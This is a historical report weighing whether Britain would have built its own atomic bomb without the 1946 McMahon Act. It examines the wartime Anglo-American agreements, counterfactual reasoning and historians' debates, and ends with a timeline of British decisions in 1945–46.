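# Would Britain have built its own atomic bomb without the McMahon Act?

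## The wartime partnership, the 1946 law and what the question means

Britain exploded its first atomic bomb on 3 October 1952, off the Monte Bello Islands in Australia, and became the third country with the weapon, after the United States and the Soviet Union. British scientists had worked on the American bomb project during the Second World War, and British leaders had expected the partnership to continue after the war, but it did not. On 1 August 1946 President Harry Truman signed the US Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut. It barred sharing restricted atomic data with any foreign country. On 8 January 1947 a small secret committee of British ministers decided to develop a British bomb.

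That order of events suggests that Britain built its own bomb because the Americans shut it out. *Atoms, Pounds and Poor Relations* (Gustafson 2000), a master's thesis on the wartime alliance, gives the simplest version of this account, in which Britain's exclusion from post-war research led to the launch of a British project. Whether this account is right depends on what would have happened otherwise. American officials began to refuse cooperation early in 1946, before Congress had voted on anything, so the McMahon Act was only one part of a longer withdrawal. "Otherwise" could therefore mean without the Act or without the whole withdrawal. This report calls the whole withdrawal "the cutoff" and uses "the Act" only for the statute.

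### The wartime bargain

The British started first. In the spring of 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two émigré physicists at Birmingham, worked out that a moderate amount of uranium-235 would make an extremely efficient explosive. The Maud Committee, a group of senior scientists, set out the steps to a uranium bomb in July 1941, and by September Winston Churchill and his chiefs of staff had accepted its advice to go ahead. In *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, the historian Brown counts this as the first decision by any state to acquire an atomic bomb.

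When President Franklin Roosevelt proposed a joint project, the British, who thought they were ahead, showed no enthusiasm. A year later they lacked the steel and skilled men to build even a pilot plant for separating uranium isotopes. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill that Britain's early research was "a dwindling asset". By then the Americans had their own Manhattan Project under General Leslie Groves and saw little reason to let British scientists in.

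Churchill and Roosevelt ended the standoff at Quebec in August 1943. Churchill later read the terms of the Quebec Agreement to the House of Commons, and Hansard's official report of the debate, *HC Deb 05 April 1954 vol 526 cc36-153* (1954), records them. The two countries agreed never to use the bomb against each other. Neither would use it against anyone else, or share information about it, without the other's consent. The president would decide Britain's share of any post-war industrial benefits. British teams then joined the Manhattan Project, and a Combined Policy Committee in Washington oversaw the collaboration.

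A second document, the Hyde Park aide-mémoire of September 1944, extended the agreement beyond the end of the war, promising full military and civilian collaboration until both sides agreed to stop. Brown writes that Roosevelt, who died the following April, told no member of his government about it. When a British officer raised the matter in June 1945, the Americans could not find their copy, which turned up years later among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide.

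In November 1945 Truman, the new British prime minister Clement Attlee and the Canadian prime minister Mackenzie King met in Washington. In a public declaration, they accepted that no country could keep a monopoly of atomic power, called for a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and promised that scientific exchange among their three countries would continue. They also signed a private memorandum promising full and effective cooperation. It reduced Britain's right of consent over the use of the bomb to a right of consultation. Groves, Secretary of State James Byrnes and the scientific adviser Vannevar Bush opposed these terms, and by Brown's account Truman soon abandoned them.

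By the end of 1945, Britain held three promises. Two were entirely secret, and so was the most important part of the third. None was a treaty, and the Senate had not approved any of them.

### What the Act forbade

The Act's main purpose was domestic. It moved the American programme from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, and most of its sections deal with ownership, licences and patents inside the United States. The trouble for Britain came from Section 10 of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, on producing fissionable material, and on using that material to generate power. The Commission could remove data from this category if it judged that publication would do no harm, but the section made no provision for sharing data with an ally while keeping it secret from others.

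Under the Act, anyone who passed on restricted data with intent to secure an advantage to a foreign nation, even a friendly one, risked a fine and up to twenty years in prison. The death penalty, which accounts of the Act often mention, applied only if a jury recommended it and the offender had meant to injure the United States.

Other sections blocked the remaining forms of cooperation. The Commission could not distribute fissionable material to any foreign government or license one to use it. No American could take part, even indirectly, in producing such material abroad. The United States could not share industrial information until Congress declared by joint resolution that effective international safeguards existed. Under Section 8, a treaty or an agreement approved by Congress would override the Act, but only if it was made after the Act became law. The Quebec and Hyde Park papers did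 not qualify because they predated the Act and were neither treaties nor approved by Congress.

None of these sections mentions Britain, and Congress mostly debated whether soldiers or civilians should control the bomb. McMahon introduced his bill on 20 December 1945. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes a sometimes bitter fight over control, in which Groves attacked the bill for its weak security provisions and the small part it gave the military. The first version had offered some prospect of international exchange. In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and the British authorities arrested Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked in the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Montreal. Brown argues that the affair strengthened the campaign for secrecy, citing the change in Section 10's heading from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information".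 The Senate passed the bill on 1 June and the House on 20 July, by 265 votes to 79.

The Nunn May spy case probably ended a chance of loosening the American system of atomic secrecy, but it did not create that system. The Manhattan Project had always kept its secrets under strict control, and FAS's *Security Classification of Information*, a history of American secrecy rules, treats the Act as a continuation of the project's rigid system. The Act still left a willing administration some room to share information. Early in 1948 American officials agreed to give Britain some technical information on the ground that this would serve the "common defense and security", the Act's own phrase for its aim.

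### Did McMahon say he would have acted differently?

The well-known report that McMahon regretted the Act comes from Churchill. He told the Commons on 5 April 1954 that he had shown the senator the Quebec Agreement two years earlier, and that McMahon had answered at once, "If we had seen this agreement there would have been no MacMahon Act."

Churchill is the only witness to the conversation. McMahon had died in July 1952, and Churchill brought it up during a quarrel, while blaming Attlee for losing the rights Churchill had won at Quebec. Nine days later an MP, Mr Nally, asked him when the meeting took place and whether he regarded his summary of it as accurate. Hansard's *HC Deb 14 April 1954 vol 526 cc1139-41* (1954) records that Churchill gave the place and date as the British Embassy in Washington on 8 January 1952, and declined to answer the rest of the question on a point of procedure.

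Churchill also had better evidence than the private remark, a public statement that he read out. In it McMahon said that nobody had disclosed the wartime agreements to him or his colleagues on the Senate committee when they framed the law. Churchill seems to have misdated this statement. He tied it to the successful British test in Australia, which took place more than two months after McMahon's death. But he also dated it a few weeks after the embassy meeting, and McMahon referred to a British explosion as still to come, so early 1952 fits. The statement is decent evidence that the committee did not know about the agreements. McMahon went no further than "we may consider rethinking the entire situation" on what the committee would have done had it known.

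The private remark cannot be literally true, because Congress needed some law to take the atomic programme out of the army's hands, whatever Roosevelt had signed. At most McMahon can have meant that the law would have made an exception for Britain. Even that is doubtful, given what happened when the administration had to tell the congressional committee on atomic energy about the Quebec terms in 1947. Brown reports that Britain's right of consent over the American bomb and its half share of the uranium from the Congo fitted poorly with the new policy of toughness towards the Soviet Union. The administration then negotiated an arrangement that ended the Quebec Agreement. Feeling in Congress may have been softer in the spring of 1946, but it's hard to believe that senators in the middle of a spy scare would have welcomed a foreign veto.

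Truman told Attlee in April 1946, six weeks before the Senate voted on the McMahon Act, that he saw no obligation to help Britain build an atomic plant. Gustafson finds that neither camp among Truman's advisers, those who wanted an American monopoly and those who wanted international control, thought the wartime agreements binding. Yet in his 1954 reply to Churchill, Attlee insisted that the Truman administration had been fully prepared to carry out its agreements and that only the Senate's Act had stopped it. He had good reason to blame the Act, whose sponsor had since died, because the alternative was to admit that an American president had broken his word to him.

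### Three claims and three worlds

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if one stated thing had been different. Fearon (1991) points out in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* that explaining an event means explaining why it happened rather than some alternative, and that historians often leave the alternative unstated. In the British case there are three possible alternatives.

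The statement that the McMahon Act "led to" the British bomb can refer to three different claims. The causal claim is that Britain would not have built a bomb without the cutoff. The timing claim is that Britain would have built one anyway, but at a different date. The cutoff might have made Britain hurry, or it might have cost Britain years spent rediscovering what the Americans already knew. The form claim is that the cutoff affected the kind of programme Britain built, including how self-contained it was, how much it cost and how secret ministers kept it. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

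The phrase "without the McMahon Act" is just as loose. It can describe at least three different worlds.

Congress could plausibly have failed to pass an atomic energy bill in 1946, since its members argued bitterly over civilian control. The army would then have kept running the Manhattan Project under its own secrecy rules, and Truman's April refusal to help Britain would have stood, leaving Britain in almost the same position. If Britain built its bomb because the Americans would not help, it would have had the same reason without the Act, so the Act by itself explains very little.

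A scenario in which the United States kept its wartime promises requires much more. The administration would have had to honour the Hyde Park paper and share designs and operating experience with Britain. Britain would still have owned no bomb, because the wartime papers promised knowledge and a say in the weapon's use but did not mention weapons for the Royal Air Force. American help would have made a British bomb cheaper and quicker to build, but it might also have made one seem less necessary, especially if London had kept the right of consent it won at Quebec. Quite possibly, Britain would have built its bomb earlier. But some British leaders could imagine stopping short of one. Brown quotes Churchill in 1951 wanting "the art rather than the article", meaning the know-how without the stockpile, until his scientific adviser Lord Cherwell talked him out of it.

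In the guarantee world, the United States gives Britain bombs or firmly commits to using its own in Britain's defence. This removes the military need most directly, so the causal claim is most likely to hold here. It is also the furthest from anything on offer in 1946. And a guarantee would address only the fear of attack, not a minister's desire for the bomb for the sake of Britain's standing or his dislike of depending on the Americans. Cherwell had told Churchill as early as 1941 that however much he trusted his neighbour, he did not want to be completely at his mercy.

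A writer can switch from one of these worlds to another without anyone noticing. Removing the Act alone gives only the no-law world, but a writer who starts there might end by describing how little Britain would have needed a bomb if it could have relied on American protection.

### How to test a might-have-been

Many historians distrust counterfactual reasoning, and E. H. Carr dismissed it as a parlour game. Fearon answers that nobody who makes causal claims can avoid it. Where experiments are impossible, the only ways to check whether one thing caused another are to imagine the case without the supposed cause or to look for real cases in which it was absent.

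The reason is partly arithmetical. Statisticians count degrees of freedom as the number of cases, minus the number of explanatory variables, minus one. Britain in 1946 is one case, so with the cutoff as the only variable there are 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 degrees of freedom, too few to support any conclusion. The researcher has to add cases, real or imaginary. Real ones, such as other American allies, may differ from Britain in ways that also affect the outcome. With imaginary ones, it is hard to know what would have happened. *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (2000) goes further, arguing that factual and counterfactual arguments differ only in degree, since both depend on their assumptions, logic and fit with the evidence.

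Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, gives the fullest set of rules for telling a useful counterfactual from a convenient one. The change should be small and easy to imagine, which Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin, the editors of a 1996 volume on the subject, call a "minimal rewrite" of history. Whatever else must change with it has to be consistent. The prediction should cover a short period and rest on generalisations supported by evidence. The analyst must allow for people who respond to the change in ways that push history back onto its old course, and must test the story against rival accounts.

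McMahon's supposed remark gives a ready-made case to try these rules on, since it amounts to a route into the kept-promises world. The starting change is that someone shows his committee the Quebec Agreement before the Senate votes on 1 June 1946. To get from there to a Britain without a bomb, four things have to follow:

1. The committee writes in an exception for Britain, and both houses accept it.
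2. Truman reverses his refusal and lets information flow.
3. The flow lasts long enough for British planners to rely on it.
4. Ministers in London, with American knowledge in hand, decide that they do not need a bomb.

One official with a copy of the document could have shown it to McMahon, but that small change is hard to reconcile with the rest of the history. The people in a position to show him worked for an administration that did not feel bound by the document, and an administration eager to disclose it in Britain's favour would already have been a different one. The counterfactual therefore requires a larger change, to Truman's circle in 1945. The spy scandal would still have broken in February.

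The chain also has four steps. Suppose, for illustration, that each had a seven in ten chance of happening given the ones before it. All four would then happen about one time in four (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24). Seven in ten seems generous for the last step, because easy access to knowledge is a reason to build as well as a reason to wait. The third step is open to the kind of correction that Levy warns about. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British programme, confessed in 1950 to having passed secrets to the Soviet Union, and his exposure ended the talks then under way on a joint programme. An exchange that survived 1946 might well have ended then too, leaving Britain hurrying to build its own bomb a few years late. A forecast from the summer of 1946 to the weapon decision of the following January covers five months and is just about defensible, but one that runs to 1952 is harder to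 defend because it must also account for Fuchs, the Soviet test of 1949 and the Korean War.

The obvious alternative is that ministers would have built the bomb whatever Washington did. If the cutoff led Britain to build it, British papers from 1945 and early 1946 should show ministers and their military advisers undecided, or content to rely on American weapons. If ministers would have built one anyway, the papers should show them already planning for it while they still expected American help. Papers from those months are better evidence here than later recollections because, as Levy notes, people who know how something turned out tend to think it was likelier all along than it seemed at the time.

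## What historians have concluded, from the official history to the opened archives

For about thirty years, almost nobody outside government could read the British papers of 1945 and 1946. A 1967 act cut the usual closure period from fifty years to thirty, so the minutes of the January 1947 weapon decision were not due for release until 1978. Margaret Gowing, who had access to the closed papers, had by then published *Independence and Deterrence* (1974), written with Lorna Arnold as her assistant. It covered the British atomic project from 1945 to the first test. Her earlier volume, *Britain and Atomic Energy* (1964), had covered the war years. Later historians have corrected her on several points, but most still start from her account.

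### The historian inside the Authority

MacLeod (2012), in *Margaret Mary Gowing*, describes how Gowing worked as historian of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, the state body that ran British nuclear work. The Authority hired her in 1959 as its archivist and historian. She was an economic historian who had spent fourteen years in the Cabinet Office, mostly on the official histories of the war at home, and she liked to say that she hadn't known an atom from a molecule. The Authority set no deadline for her first book and let her choose her own themes. She could read every department's records, however secret, including those of the Cabinet Office, Downing Street and the Foreign Office, except for an undisclosed quantity of intelligence material. She also talked to the people who had done the work, including General Groves in the United States and the physicist James Chadwick, who had refused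 to help an earlier historian sent by the Cabinet Office.

In return, officials vetted her drafts and the Authority removed her footnotes. Readers could not consult the references for the first book until 1980, sixteen years after publication, or those for the second until 1983, nine years after publication. Until then, they had to take her account of the official papers on trust. She and Arnold had to write their chapters on the bomb tests in an office at the Aldermaston weapons establishment, and could not take their notes out of it.

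The vetting seems to have altered less than one might expect. MacLeod reports that officials asked for few changes to the first book. The second made some of them uncomfortable, because the Foreign Office did not want to read that the Americans had repeatedly misled Britain. A more serious problem is that Gowing's 1974 volumes say little about the wider Cold War and avoid nuclear intelligence, including the Fuchs case, which was still too sensitive. A history that leaves out what ministers learned from secret sources about the Soviet Union makes their decision look less like a response to a threat than it may have been.

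Gowing shared the outrage of her mentor, the historian Keith Hancock, at the sudden end in 1945 of Lend-Lease, the programme under which the United States had supplied its allies. MacLeod thinks that her doubts about American cooperation influenced critical parts of her writing. One of her closest allies at the Authority, its chairman Sir Roger Makins, had been a diplomat in Washington while Congress was passing the McMahon Act. These loyalties gave her a strong temptation to blame American bad faith for Britain's decision to build the bomb, and her verdict deserves more weight because she did not.

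### "Emerged" and "no option"

In her 1964 book, Gowing found that the idea of an independent deterrent, a nuclear force that Britain would own and could use without anyone's consent, was already entrenched during the war. Cherwell's 1941 remark to Churchill about not wanting to be at a neighbour's mercy fits her view. If she is right, the wish for a British bomb predated the quarrel with Washington by several years.

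Ten years later Gowing wrote that the decision to make the bomb had "emerged" from a body of general assumptions. Ministers felt, almost by instinct, that a great power must have every major new weapon, and that Britain needed this one to deter an enemy who might acquire it. They were not responding to an immediate military threat. On this account, it is hard to identify a meeting at which the question was really open.

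But she also wrote that if Britain wanted to be sure of an atomic deterrent, it had "no option" except to make its own. The Foreign Office historians' *What's the Context?* (2022), published for the seventy-fifth anniversary of the weapon decision, ends with this statement. It makes the decision sound imposed from outside rather than an unforced one that emerged from assumptions.

"Emerged" describes how ministers came to their decision, while "no option" describes what they had to do once they had a certain aim. If ministers already meant to build a bomb, the McMahon Act could have given them a good reason to do so, and one to cite when asked about the expense, without changing their decision.

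The "no option" sentence also depends on its opening condition, that Britain wanted to be sure. According to that sentence, Britain lacked dependable protection. In January 1947 the United States had not committed itself to defending Britain with atomic weapons, and the North Atlantic alliance was more than two years away. Repealing the McMahon Act would not have provided that protection.

Gowing's two statements therefore lead to the same answer in two of the three imagined cases. Britain builds a bomb if there is no Act but Truman's refusal still stands. It also builds one if the Americans keep their wartime promises, since shared designs deter nobody until somebody makes a weapon from them. The statements could lead to different answers only if the Americans guarantee Britain's defence, which might have met the need for protection but not the belief that a great power should have its own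 bomb. Gowing's stress on instinct suggests that she would have expected a British bomb even then, as does her phrase about being sure, because an ally can withdraw a guarantee.

Gowing thus gives very little support to the causal claim but a good deal to the form claim. In MacLeod's summary, she showed that Britain neglected its Commonwealth and European ties for the sake of an American partnership, then had to find its own way at great expense. She also judged that close collaboration had been unattainable all along, though she did not present this as a counterfactual claim. If she was right, showing McMahon the Quebec Agreement in time would not have saved the partnership.

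She was less definite about timing. Christopher Hinton, the engineer who had run the industrial side of the project, complained that her story had to stop when all anyone could say was that Britain had produced an obsolete bomb more slowly than the Russians. But he was comparing Britain with the Soviet Union, not with a Britain that had kept American help.

### Prestige or strategy

Much of the later argument concerns what the "general assumptions" contained. In *Dissenting Visions*, a Finnish doctoral thesis on British atomic policy in 1945 and 1946, Roitto (2015) follows John Baylis in dividing scholars into two camps. Gowing, A. J. R. Groom and G. M. Dillon stress political influence and prestige, while Ian Clark, Nicholas Wheeler and others stress strategic calculation. Which camp is right affects whether Britain would have built a bomb without the McMahon Act, because American help could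 have satisfied some motives and not others.

The opening of the files only partly explains this division. Andrew Pierre's *Nuclear Politics* (1972) already emphasised strategy, though Pierre had only limited access to official sources. Groom argued two years later that the British did not begin to think about nuclear strategy until they were well on the way to having a usable force, which would mean the mid-1950s. Emanuel Shinwell, Labour's minister of defence in 1950, had lent some support to this view in 1955, when he told the Commons that the government had never regarded the bomb as a deterrent.

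Wheeler (1988), in *The Roles Played by the British Chiefs of Staff Committee*, challenged this view with newly released files. The Chiefs of Staff headed the three armed services and jointly advised ministers. Earlier writers had treated them as a quarrelsome body with little influence on nuclear policy. Wheeler pointed out that Shinwell had not belonged to GEN 75, the small committee of ministers that handled atomic policy after the war, and so was a poor witness to its thinking. Gowing had accepted that the beginnings of a theory of deterrence appeared early in the Chiefs' papers, but Wheeler argued that she was wrong to suppose it made little difference.

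Wheeler finds that disagreements between the services were often about how a future war would be fought, not just about protecting their budgets. He also argues that scholars who look for quarrels between departments overlook the beliefs that nearly everyone in the defence establishment shared. The following year he and Clark published *The British Origins of Nuclear Strategy*, which drew on records including those of the Chiefs of Staff. They ask directly why Britain decided in 1947 to build a bomb, and argue that British thinking about deterrence was distinctive and contributed to early theory on the subject.

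Baylis's *Ambiguity and Deterrence* (1995) brought the two camps closer together. According to Roitto, Baylis argued that the atomic work of 1945 to 1947 went ahead with deterrence in mind, and that people who wanted prestige could still think strategically. That seems sensible, since a chief of staff in 1946 probably couldn't have said whether he cared more about deterrence or prestige.

The files of the Chiefs of Staff correct Gowing's account of strategy, but they weaken her explanation of the decision much less. The beliefs shared across the defence establishment were similar to the general assumptions she described. Wheeler's work adds that one of these beliefs was strategic, that the way to prevent an atomic attack was to be able to retaliate.

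Wheeler warns that his assessment of foreign threats is incomplete. The Ministry of Defence had kept back some of the key nuclear papers, and the public archive contained no records from the Joint Intelligence Committee, whose reports shaped the Chiefs' view of those threats. Gowing's book is weak on the same subject, for different reasons. The view that no immediate danger drove ministers to the bomb therefore rests on thin evidence.

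The strategic reading is slightly more compatible with the causal claim than Gowing's is, because an American guarantee could in principle have deterred an attack. But the British worried that such a promise might be unreliable. Wheeler finds that in 1950, around the time of the Korean War, the Chiefs grew more anxious about the risks of depending on the United States.

### What the published cabinet papers show about motive

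The historian Peter Hennessy reproduced the main cabinet documents in facsimile in *Cabinets and the Bomb* (2007). The title of his opening essay, *The Nuclear Certificate*, comes from the French writer Raymond Aron, who described Britain's later pursuit of the hydrogen bomb as a search for a "certificate of grandeur". Hennessy regards the British bomb as at least as much a political weapon as a military one, a view closer to Gowing's than to Wheeler's.

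Hennessy also writes of insurance certificates, taken out in case the United States withdrew its nuclear protection from western Europe. A country has a reason to take out such insurance only if it has protection to lose, so this motive would have survived an American guarantee to Britain and might even have been stronger with one. But he is writing about sixty years of decisions, and in 1947 Britain had no American guarantee to insure.

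Sir Michael Quinlan's *Introduction* to the same collection supplies the best evidence for the claim that the McMahon Act led Britain to build its own bomb. Quinlan, who had been the senior civil servant at the Ministry of Defence, found several reasons in the papers for having the bomb, including prestige, influence with the United States and a place in disarmament talks. He found almost no trace of "straight Gaullisme", by which he meant the belief that a great historic nation should never place its ultimate trust in anyone else. If that belief was really absent in 1947, ministers might have been willing to rely on an American promise.

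The written record may understate British distrust of the United States. For most of the sixty years that Quinlan surveys, Britain was again working closely with the Americans, and officials had little reason to write down that they could not be trusted. The minutes are also poor evidence of what ministers felt. Hennessy warns that the Cabinet Office recorded discussions in an austere style, and that Bevin's well-known demand for a Union Jack on the bomb does not appear in the record of the meeting. We know of it because one of the scientific advisers present recalled it on BBC television in 1982. The minutes could easily have omitted other remarks about national independence.

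Quinlan did not think the stated reasons fully explained the decision. The British Academy's *Upgrading Britain's nuclear deterrent* quotes his description of ministers looking for "a set of rationales to clothe that gut decision". If he was right, a more generous American policy might have removed one of the rationales without changing the decision. His remark covers governments from Attlee's to Blair's, and it fits well with Gowing's view that the decision "emerged".

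### The quarrel with Washington

Other historians have concentrated on the Americans. Timothy Botti's *The Long Wait* (1987) follows the Anglo-American nuclear relationship after the war. Roitto cites it for the point that the British knew early on that their position was weak, because others could read the Quebec and Hyde Park papers as covering only the war, and Congress could overturn them. Roitto also writes that American reluctance to honour the agreements surprised the British. Both can be true, since people often know that a promise is unenforceable and still expect the other side to keep it. But if the British had foreseen the danger, the cutoff cannot have been what first made them think about managing alone.

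Septimus Paul's *Nuclear Rivals* (2000) is harsher on the Americans. In Roitto's summary, Paul attributes the breakdown of cooperation to a deliberate American strategy. Roitto finds the idea attractive but thinks that Paul chose his sources to suit it and used too few British ones. He noticed that Paul dates some exchanges in Parliament a day late, which suggests that Paul took them from *The Times* rather than Hansard. Roitto argues, more cautiously, that the United States seems to have used its atomic advantage to strengthen its position against Britain as well as the Soviet Union.

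Even if Paul is entirely right about why Britain lost American help, he doesn't show what Britain would have done with it, which is what the causal claim is about. His argument does bear on how much the Act mattered, since a deliberate refusal to help would probably have continued without it. John Simpson's *The Independent Nuclear State* (1983) traces the British military programme and its American connections over four decades. It is also more useful for the form claim than for the causal claim, since it deals with how independent the British force really was. Simpson was one of Wheeler's two supervisors at Southampton.

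Graham Farmelo's *Churchill's Bomb* (2013) dates the missed chance to 1941, when Britain could still have bargained as an equal, and blames Churchill for the cool response to Roosevelt's offer of a joint project. If Farmelo is right, a British mistake made five years before the McMahon Act did much to shape the British programme. But a stronger wartime agreement might not have lasted after the war, given how little the Truman administration felt bound by the one Churchill did get.

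The historian Steven Shapin offers the most elaborate counterfactual in this literature in his London Review of Books review of Farmelo's *Churchill's Bomb*. He imagines a war in which the Germans take Moscow in September 1941, V-3 rockets fall on London, and an atomic bomb dropped on Berlin kills the Nazi leaders. The scenario changes too many things at once to isolate the effect of any one of them, and it does not address 1946, the year of the McMahon Act.

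### Officials, Parliament and the date of the decision

Roitto challenges Gowing most directly. Gowing wrote that the Commons never held a debate devoted to atomic energy under the Labour government, and later historians repeated her picture of an uninterested Parliament. Roitto went through Hansard for 1945 and 1946 and counted at least 150 occasions when members raised the subject. He concedes that she was partly right, because most of these were questions or passages in debates on something else, but he argues that these interventions limited what ministers could do. The government had publicly committed itself to international control of atomic energy through the United Nations, and members kept asking about it while British officials were trying to arrange secret cooperation with Washington.

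The part of his thesis about those officials matters more for the McMahon question. The ministers who took office in July 1945 knew very little about atomic matters and depended on civil servants and diplomats who had worked with the wartime agreements. Roitto uses formerly secret government files and diplomatic correspondence to argue that these advisers moved the new government away from open internationalism and towards secret cooperation with the Americans, aimed at obtaining the bomb.

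On Roitto's account, cooperation with the United States was a way for Britain to get the bomb. If that is right, the usual story is wrong to treat the two as alternatives, with Britain turning to its own bomb when it lost American help. Britain would then have had its bomb sooner if it had kept that help, which supports a version of the timing claim in which the cutoff caused delay. Roitto's thesis implies this counterfactual, but its stated aim is to explain policy changes within a single year.

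His findings also complicate Gowing's idea of an entrenched assumption. He identifies five turning points in British policy between August 1945 and August 1946. At the start, Labour's hopes for the United Nations included a possible ban on atomic weapons. An effective international ban could also have left Britain without a bomb, and at least some people in London took the idea seriously, though most writers who imagine that outcome assume a more generous United States. A ban also needed Soviet agreement, and American refusal to share information was not the main obstacle to it.

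Roitto calls it a "myth" that Britain gave the go-ahead for its bomb in 1947. *What's the Context?* keeps the traditional date but gives it less importance, arguing that the meeting of 8 January formalised what many people had assumed since Hiroshima. It points out that nobody objected when Churchill told the Commons in November 1945 that he took it as agreed that Britain should make atomic bombs. It also quotes Hennessy's judgement in *The Secret State* that an "atomic bias" ran through all the discussions of GEN 75.

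This is partly an argument about what counts as a decision. A committee can approve a factory that only makes sense if it means to build a weapon, and still put off approving the weapon. But the dates matter, because the Act cannot have caused any commitment that ministers made before August 1946, and the wider cutoff of American cooperation cannot have caused any that they made before it began early that year.

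The 2022 account gives the American refusal a real but limited part in Britain's decision. It describes a government that felt vulnerable, wanted independence and went ahead against the wishes of its closest ally, though it could not afford the cost. According to the account, Attlee never gave up on cooperation with the United States but was determined that Britain should have its own bomb. The account was also written with access to the minutes of the January meeting, which Gowing's first readers lacked and which are now in print in the official series *Documents on British Policy Overseas*.

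They go too far, though, when they write that decisions to acquire or renew atomic weapons are "impossible not to take". They refer readers there to Matthew Jones's *Official History of the UK Strategic Nuclear Deterrent* (2017), whose first volume covers 1945 to 1964. Most of that period falls after the first British test, so the book is mainly relevant to the form claim, since it describes how a force of British bombers gave way to one that relied on American missiles. British governments have always decided to keep the bomb, but that does not show that the first of them had no choice. Hennessy begins his collection with Aron's warning against this "retrospective deterministic illusion", and asks readers to remember how uncertain the future looked to the people making the decisions.

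### How independent are the historians of one another?

Many writers doubt that the cutoff caused the bomb, but several of them took their account of British policy from Gowing, so their agreement with her adds very little evidence. Roitto notes that Elisabeth Barker, writing in 1983 about Britain's place between the superpowers, left out the atomic question because Gowing had already covered it "brilliantly". The American historians Gregg Herken and Fraser Harbutt relied on Gowing for the British side. Rhiannon Vickers, in her 2004 history of Labour's foreign policy, gives two reasons for the decision, strategic need and the wish to halt the appearance of decline, and cites an article by Gowing for the second.

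Historians who went back to the files provide a better test of the claim that the McMahon Act led Britain to build its own bomb. They found more strategic thinking than Gowing had described and a more active Parliament, and several of them dated the real commitment to a bomb earlier than January 1947. The first two findings hardly affect the claim, but the third weakens it. The simple story that Britain started its own project because the United States had shut it out appears now mainly in general accounts such as Gustafson's.

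Very few of these historians say outright what would have happened without the McMahon Act. Gowing comes closest, with a conditional sentence about being sure of a deterrent, and the rest mostly leave readers to work out the alternative. The most defensible argument that the Act led to the British bomb builds on Gowing's condition and holds that ministers wanted protection above all and would have accepted a firm American promise instead of a bomb of their own. The North Atlantic Treaty gave them something like that promise in April 1949, but they continued with the bomb programme, whose reactors were under construction and much of whose money was already committed.

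## What Britain had decided before the law was passed

When Truman signed the McMahon Act, Britain already had a research establishment under way, an organisation for making plutonium, a former chief of the air staff in charge of it, and a recommendation from its military leaders to acquire atomic bombs. The main steps came in this order:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1941 | The Maud Committee reports that Britain could make a uranium bomb |
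| 29 October 1945 | Attlee announces an atomic research establishment |
| 7 November 1945 | Churchill tells the Commons he takes British bombs as agreed |
| 16 November 1945 | Truman, Attlee and Mackenzie King sign the memorandum on "full and effective cooperation" |
| 18 December 1945 | GEN 75, Attlee's atomic committee, approves a plutonium plant |
| 20 December 1945 | McMahon introduces his bill |
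| 1 January 1946 | The government announces William Penney's appointment |
| March 1946 | Lord Portal takes charge of production |
| 15 April 1946 | The Combined Policy Committee reaches deadlock |
| 20 April 1946 | Truman refuses to help with a British plant |
| 6 June 1946 | Attlee sends a long protest |
| 22 July 1946 | The Cabinet's Defence Committee accepts the Chiefs of Staff's recommendation |
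| 1 August 1946 | Truman signs the McMahon Act |
| 9 August 1946 | The Air Staff formally requests a bomb |

### What Attlee inherited

The Maud Committee thought in 1941 that a bomb might be ready within two years, though it admitted that the work might need more resources than Britain had. Churchill and his chiefs of staff agreed to go ahead. According to Hennessy's *The Nuclear Certificate*, no Cabinet or Cabinet committee took part in nuclear decisions until Attlee came to office. Churchill and his chiefs wanted the bomb for the war they were fighting, so their decision is only weak evidence that a Labour government would want one in peacetime, after the war had drained the country's gold and dollars.

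The new government kept to its predecessor's policy on atomic matters. On the day of the Hiroshima bombing, *Statement by Prime Minister Attlee and Former Prime Minister Churchill* (1945) gave the public an account of Britain's part in the bomb that Churchill had prepared before he lost office. The government also inherited the proposal for the research establishment. A group of British scientists, including Chadwick and John Cockcroft, had drawn it up in Washington in November 1944, and the wartime atomic committee had endorsed it the following April. When Attlee announced the establishment to the Commons, he said it would cost about £1 million to build and £500,000 a year to run.

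Britain had already told the Americans about its plans. The US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* for October 1945 show Lord Halifax, the British ambassador, describing an establishment that would cover all aspects of atomic energy and include a pile, as reactors were then called. Halifax added that his government was considering large-scale plants to produce fissile material but had reached no conclusion. An American official, George Harrison, asked whether the pile meant that Britain would soon want a bigger share of the uranium. Chadwick thought it too early to discuss that, because the government had not yet settled its policy on production.

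By the usual account, the question of a British bomb was still formally open two days after Attlee's announcement. It is therefore easy to overrate Churchill's remark the following week that British bombs were already agreed. As leader of the opposition, he could not commit the government. *What's the Context?* treats the silence that met him as telling, but ministers may have agreed with him or may only have wanted to avoid discussing a secret. *Time* reported in the same month that Churchill and Bevin, the foreign secretary, had both urged the House to accept a temporary American monopoly of atomic manufacture. To hold both opinions, Churchill must have expected British bombs to follow later with American goodwill, rather than as an answer to an American refusal.

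### The production decision

Ministers settled the question of production on 18 December 1945. The British Academy's *List of Documents and Illustrations* for Hennessy's collection includes the minutes of that day's GEN 75 meeting and a memorandum on the atomic bomb that Attlee wrote for the committee on 28 August, less than three weeks after Nagasaki.

The scientists had disagreed about which explosive to make. Those who had spent the war in Britain favoured uranium-235, which a factory has to separate from ordinary uranium. Those who had worked in America wanted plutonium, which forms inside a pile and is then extracted from the used fuel. They argued that it made a more efficient explosive, although Britain had little experience of the chemistry or the metallurgy. Britain chose plutonium mainly because a pile would cost less than a separation factory of equivalent output. A pile would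 also make better use of scarce uranium.

Ministers considered a plan for a pile and a chemical plant that could produce enough plutonium for about fifteen bombs a year. It would cost around £20 million, some twenty times the cost of building the research establishment. GEN 75 approved the plan "with the highest urgency and importance".

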